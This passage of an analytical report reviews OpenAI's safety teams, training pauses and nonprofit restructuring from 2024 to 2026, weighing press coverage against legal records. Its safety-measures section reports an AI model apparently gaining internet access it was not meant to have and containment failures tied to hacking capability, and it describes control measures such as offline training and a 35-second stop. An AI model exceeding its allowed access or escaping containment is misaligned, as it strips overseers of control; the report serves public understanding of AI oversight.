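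The departures continued in 2026. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February, and the team's former leader, Josh Achiam, resigned in July. Days later, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving. Gizmodo compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety work to release products faster. Heidecke left during a reorganisation that put research and safety under one executive, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The new structure could give safety staff more influence over research, or make them easier to overrule.

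In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI has now closed three safety teams in a little over two years, including Superalignment and Mission Alignment. These closures are better evidence than the resignations because they were the company's own decisions, and readers don't have to guess at anyone's motives. They show that OpenAI kept rearranging its safety work, but not whether it did less of it.

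David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit that autumn after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His job makes him an unusually good witness to how launches worked. But he was criticising the whole industry, and other companies had similar trouble. In a single week in February, senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, several with public warnings, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

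### OpenAI's safety measures in 2026

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it stopped training its most advanced models twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its Astra models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

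Pausing sets a company back against its rivals, so pauses count for more than statements of concern. OpenAI was also partly following its own rules when it paused in August, since they require it to slow down when a model might create new routes to severe harm. That is better than its record on the computing pledge. But both pauses came after containment failures, and in the first case the damage had already reached another company. Futurism also reported this side of the story. Despite its ominous headline, Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) gave both reasons for the August pause and quoted OpenAI's explanation.

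OpenAI then changed how it trains models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, requires the company to train its most advanced models without a live internet connection and to review each one before staff can use it and again before release. The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

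The November rules also require safety cases, in which developers argue from evidence that a system is safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI had explained its thinking on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or reactors. The standard is therefore still unsettled, and OpenAI largely decides for itself whether a case is good enough. Three days after that document came out, the *Journal* reported that the company had fired Wang, who had helped to lead its work on safety cases.

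## Company plans and legal records: the fight over the nonprofit

The charity that founded OpenAI has the legal power to overrule the company's managers on safety. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's leaders, two state attorneys general and Elon Musk fought over how much of that power the charity should keep. Landymore wrote about the final deal in October 2025, and Tangermann had covered the subject that August. Futurism also published two articles by unknown authors in September 2024.

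The dispute started with money. OpenAI's capped-profit subsidiary, created in 2019, owed the nonprofit all profits above its investors' caps. Five years later, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and trying to raise another $6.5 billion.

### The September 2024 reports

On 25 September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) reported that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake but lose control, and that the profit caps would be removed. Altman might get shares for the first time. Chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, resigned the same day.

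Futurism paired the departures with the restructuring in the headline "OpenAI Execs Mass Quit as Company Removes Control From Nonprofit Board". The article says executives were "seemingly far less impressed with the plans" than investors, but it quotes none of the three who left. Murati had said she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". Altman told staff that the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably". He also said the restructuring wasn't the reason, according to the newsletter Transformer.

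People tend to be polite when they resign, and Altman had every reason to play down a connection. But Murati later testified that he had undermined her, which suggests a different grievance, if she had one. Meyer and Goldman noticed the same coincidence but concluded more cautiously that her exit might help OpenAI look like a normal company, since investors would probably prefer a leadership without anyone associated with Altman's firing.

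The headline also presents a plan as something OpenAI was already doing, while the text says the company was still settling the details. Futurism claims that the 2019 subsidiary made Musk "quit in disgust", the phrase Christian had used about Leike, but Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, before the subsidiary existed.

The second article begins by saying that OpenAI had "announced" it would take control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI had made no such announcement, and Futurism later attributes the news to Reuters. The mistake may come from Karen Hao's piece in *The Atlantic*, which the article quotes and which also refers to changes "announced yesterday". Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, said the directors had discussed giving Altman shares but had decided nothing.

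The article's best point comes from Jeffrey Wu, who told *Vox* that AI companies have an incentive to disregard some of the costs and risks of what they release. Futurism calls him an "OpenAI safety researcher", although Fortune (2024) had listed him a month earlier among those who had left. The label doesn't weaken his argument about incentives, but readers could easily take him for a current employee criticising the plan.

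### Who sat on the safety committee

The first September article also says that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May "only to put Altman in charge of a replacement safety board". Altman did lead a new Safety and Security Committee that spring. But on 17 September, more than a week before the article appeared, Fortune reported that he was no longer a member.

The new chairman was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The other members included Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI also gave the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

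Futurism cited Altman's role as evidence that OpenAI's commitment to accountability was "shaky at best". It left out the change in that role, so readers got an outdated fact and missed the best recent evidence against the claim. Calling the committee a "replacement" for the Superalignment team is also misleading, because the team did research, while the committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

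### OpenAI publishes a plan, then drops it

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan close to what Reuters had reported. Fortune (2024) reported that the business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would hold shares in it. The nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Futurism had been right about what OpenAI's leaders wanted, but it reported the nonprofit's loss of control as settled when it wasn't.

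OpenAI argued, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted and mocked, that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because training advanced models costs enormous sums and investors may hesitate to fund a company whose directors owe them nothing. Anthropic and Musk's xAI were already public benefit corporations. But OpenAI's plan would have ended the mission's priority over investors' profits.

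In April 2025, a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan. Their open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, rather than to build AGI. Both attorneys general had leverage because California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

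On 5 May 2025, OpenAI "backed down", as Fortune (2025) put it, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Landymore later wrote that OpenAI had abandoned its original plan "amid a lawsuit from Musk". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI was negotiating with her and Bonta for their consent, so their part in the reversal is hard to dismiss.

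Three months later, Tangermann wrote in *The Money OpenAI Is Making by Betraying Its Nonprofit Roots Is Obscene* that Altman had "effectively" erased those roots. He mentioned the May promise but dismissed it because "actions speak far louder than words". His main evidence was a proposed share sale that would value OpenAI at about $500 billion. This was a secondary sale, in which existing shareholders sell their shares to new ones, so the proceeds wouldn't have gone to OpenAI. The high valuation does show how much investors expected to earn, which is a fair reason to worry about their influence, but it doesn't show who controlled the company.

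### Landymore on the October 2025 deal

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake in the new public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27 percent. Landymore's article, *OpenAI Successfully Sheds Its Roots as an Ethical Non-Profit*, reports both stakes accurately and acknowledges that the Foundation remains in control, but its headline, as usual, makes a stronger claim than the text.

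Landymore explains well why the deal mattered to investors and how it changed Microsoft's rights. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, had promised OpenAI $30 billion but could withhold about $10 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. Microsoft's old contract would have ended its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The new contract lets Microsoft keep access after that point, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", and requires an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim to have reached AGI.

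But Landymore doesn't mention the attorneys general, the conditions they set or the safety committee. He thinks it "extremely doubtful" that the nonprofit will have more than a ceremonial role, and supports this mainly by citing OpenAI's need for capital, its polluting data centres and the psychological harm its products cause. The last two are complaints about OpenAI's conduct, and readers don't learn from them what the Foundation can do.

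### The attorneys general's conditions

The Foundation controls the corporation through a special class of shares, called Class N. While it holds these shares, it alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create most new kinds of voting shares.

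Under the safety conditions, directors deciding safety and security questions may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter, the committee's chairman, can't sit on the corporation's board but may attend all the board's meetings.

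OpenAI must also give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a weakening of its rights. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with what came before. The table condenses four of its comparisons.

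| Question | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What control does the nonprofit have? | Control down to management level | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| What must directors put first? | The mission | At best, a balance between the mission and shareholders | The mission, but only on safety and security |
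| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The campaigners judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but a "significant downgrade" from the old structure. Their assessment is more useful than Landymore's verdict because it separates what OpenAI wanted from what it got. They also called the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss". That loss is probably the best support for Landymore's headline, yet he treats the AGI clause mostly as a business dispute that OpenAI and Microsoft had now settled.

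### How much the formal control is worth

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told reporters that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Altman's firing is a counterexample, but the directors soon had to take him back. The episode therefore supports a slightly weaker version of Weissman's point, that the nonprofit had the power to act but couldn't uphold its decision.

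Not For Private Gain found more specific weaknesses. When the deal closed, the Foundation and the corporation had the same directors apart from one person, and the conditions required only one more Foundation-only director within a year. Directors on both boards must protect the mission at the Foundation while serving both the mission and shareholders at the corporation. If they think mostly like company directors, the Foundation's right to replace the corporation's directors won't achieve much, since they would be replacing themselves.

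Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year. While the Foundation owns 26 percent, removal against its wishes is fairly unlikely. If votes are proportional to shares, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it. This protection would shrink if the Foundation sold its stake.

A September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published sets out some of the safety committee's powers. The Foundation's right to extra shares also gives it a reason to want fast growth, which could make its directors less willing to hold back a profitable model.

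Other critics pointed to OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. A scholar of nonprofits writing for The Fletcher School called this a significant shift. The removal looks bad, but the legal conditions matter more, because they bind the corporation to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Delaware describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI.

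OpenAI defends the deal by arguing that it serves the charity too. Taylor said it would let the company "keep pushing the frontier of AI" under a structure meant to ensure that progress serves everyone, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Ditches the 'Non' in 'Non-Profit'*. The Foundation also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without a timetable for spending it. Bonta said his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and would not oppose the plan in court, Fortune (2025) reported.

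### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming they had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and award $150 billion to a charitable trust. Altman and the other founders replied that he had known about their plans all along.

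The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, including evidence about Altman's firing, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

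Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, made clear that the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. So neither OpenAI nor Futurism's writers can fairly cite the case as proof that the company kept or broke its promises. Musk was also a poor champion for the cause, since he owned a competing AI company with its own investors. PBS reported that he called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

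### The Foundation in late 2026

By December 2026 the Foundation had $167 billion in assets, which made it the largest charity in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* found the figure in a tax filing and that it includes the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Most of that wealth therefore depends on the success of the company the Foundation is supposed to restrain.

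OpenAI has also filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, a possibility Landymore had pointed out in 2025. In July 2026, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI explain its governance risks to investors before the sale. Bracy (2026), a member of the coalition, warned in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board through its Class N shares.

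Landymore criticized the Foundation because he expected it to be ceremonial, while Bracy warned investors that it might put its mission ahead of the share price. On paper, Bracy is right. California also told the coalition that it was still investigating OpenAI, even after Bonta had consented to the restructuring.
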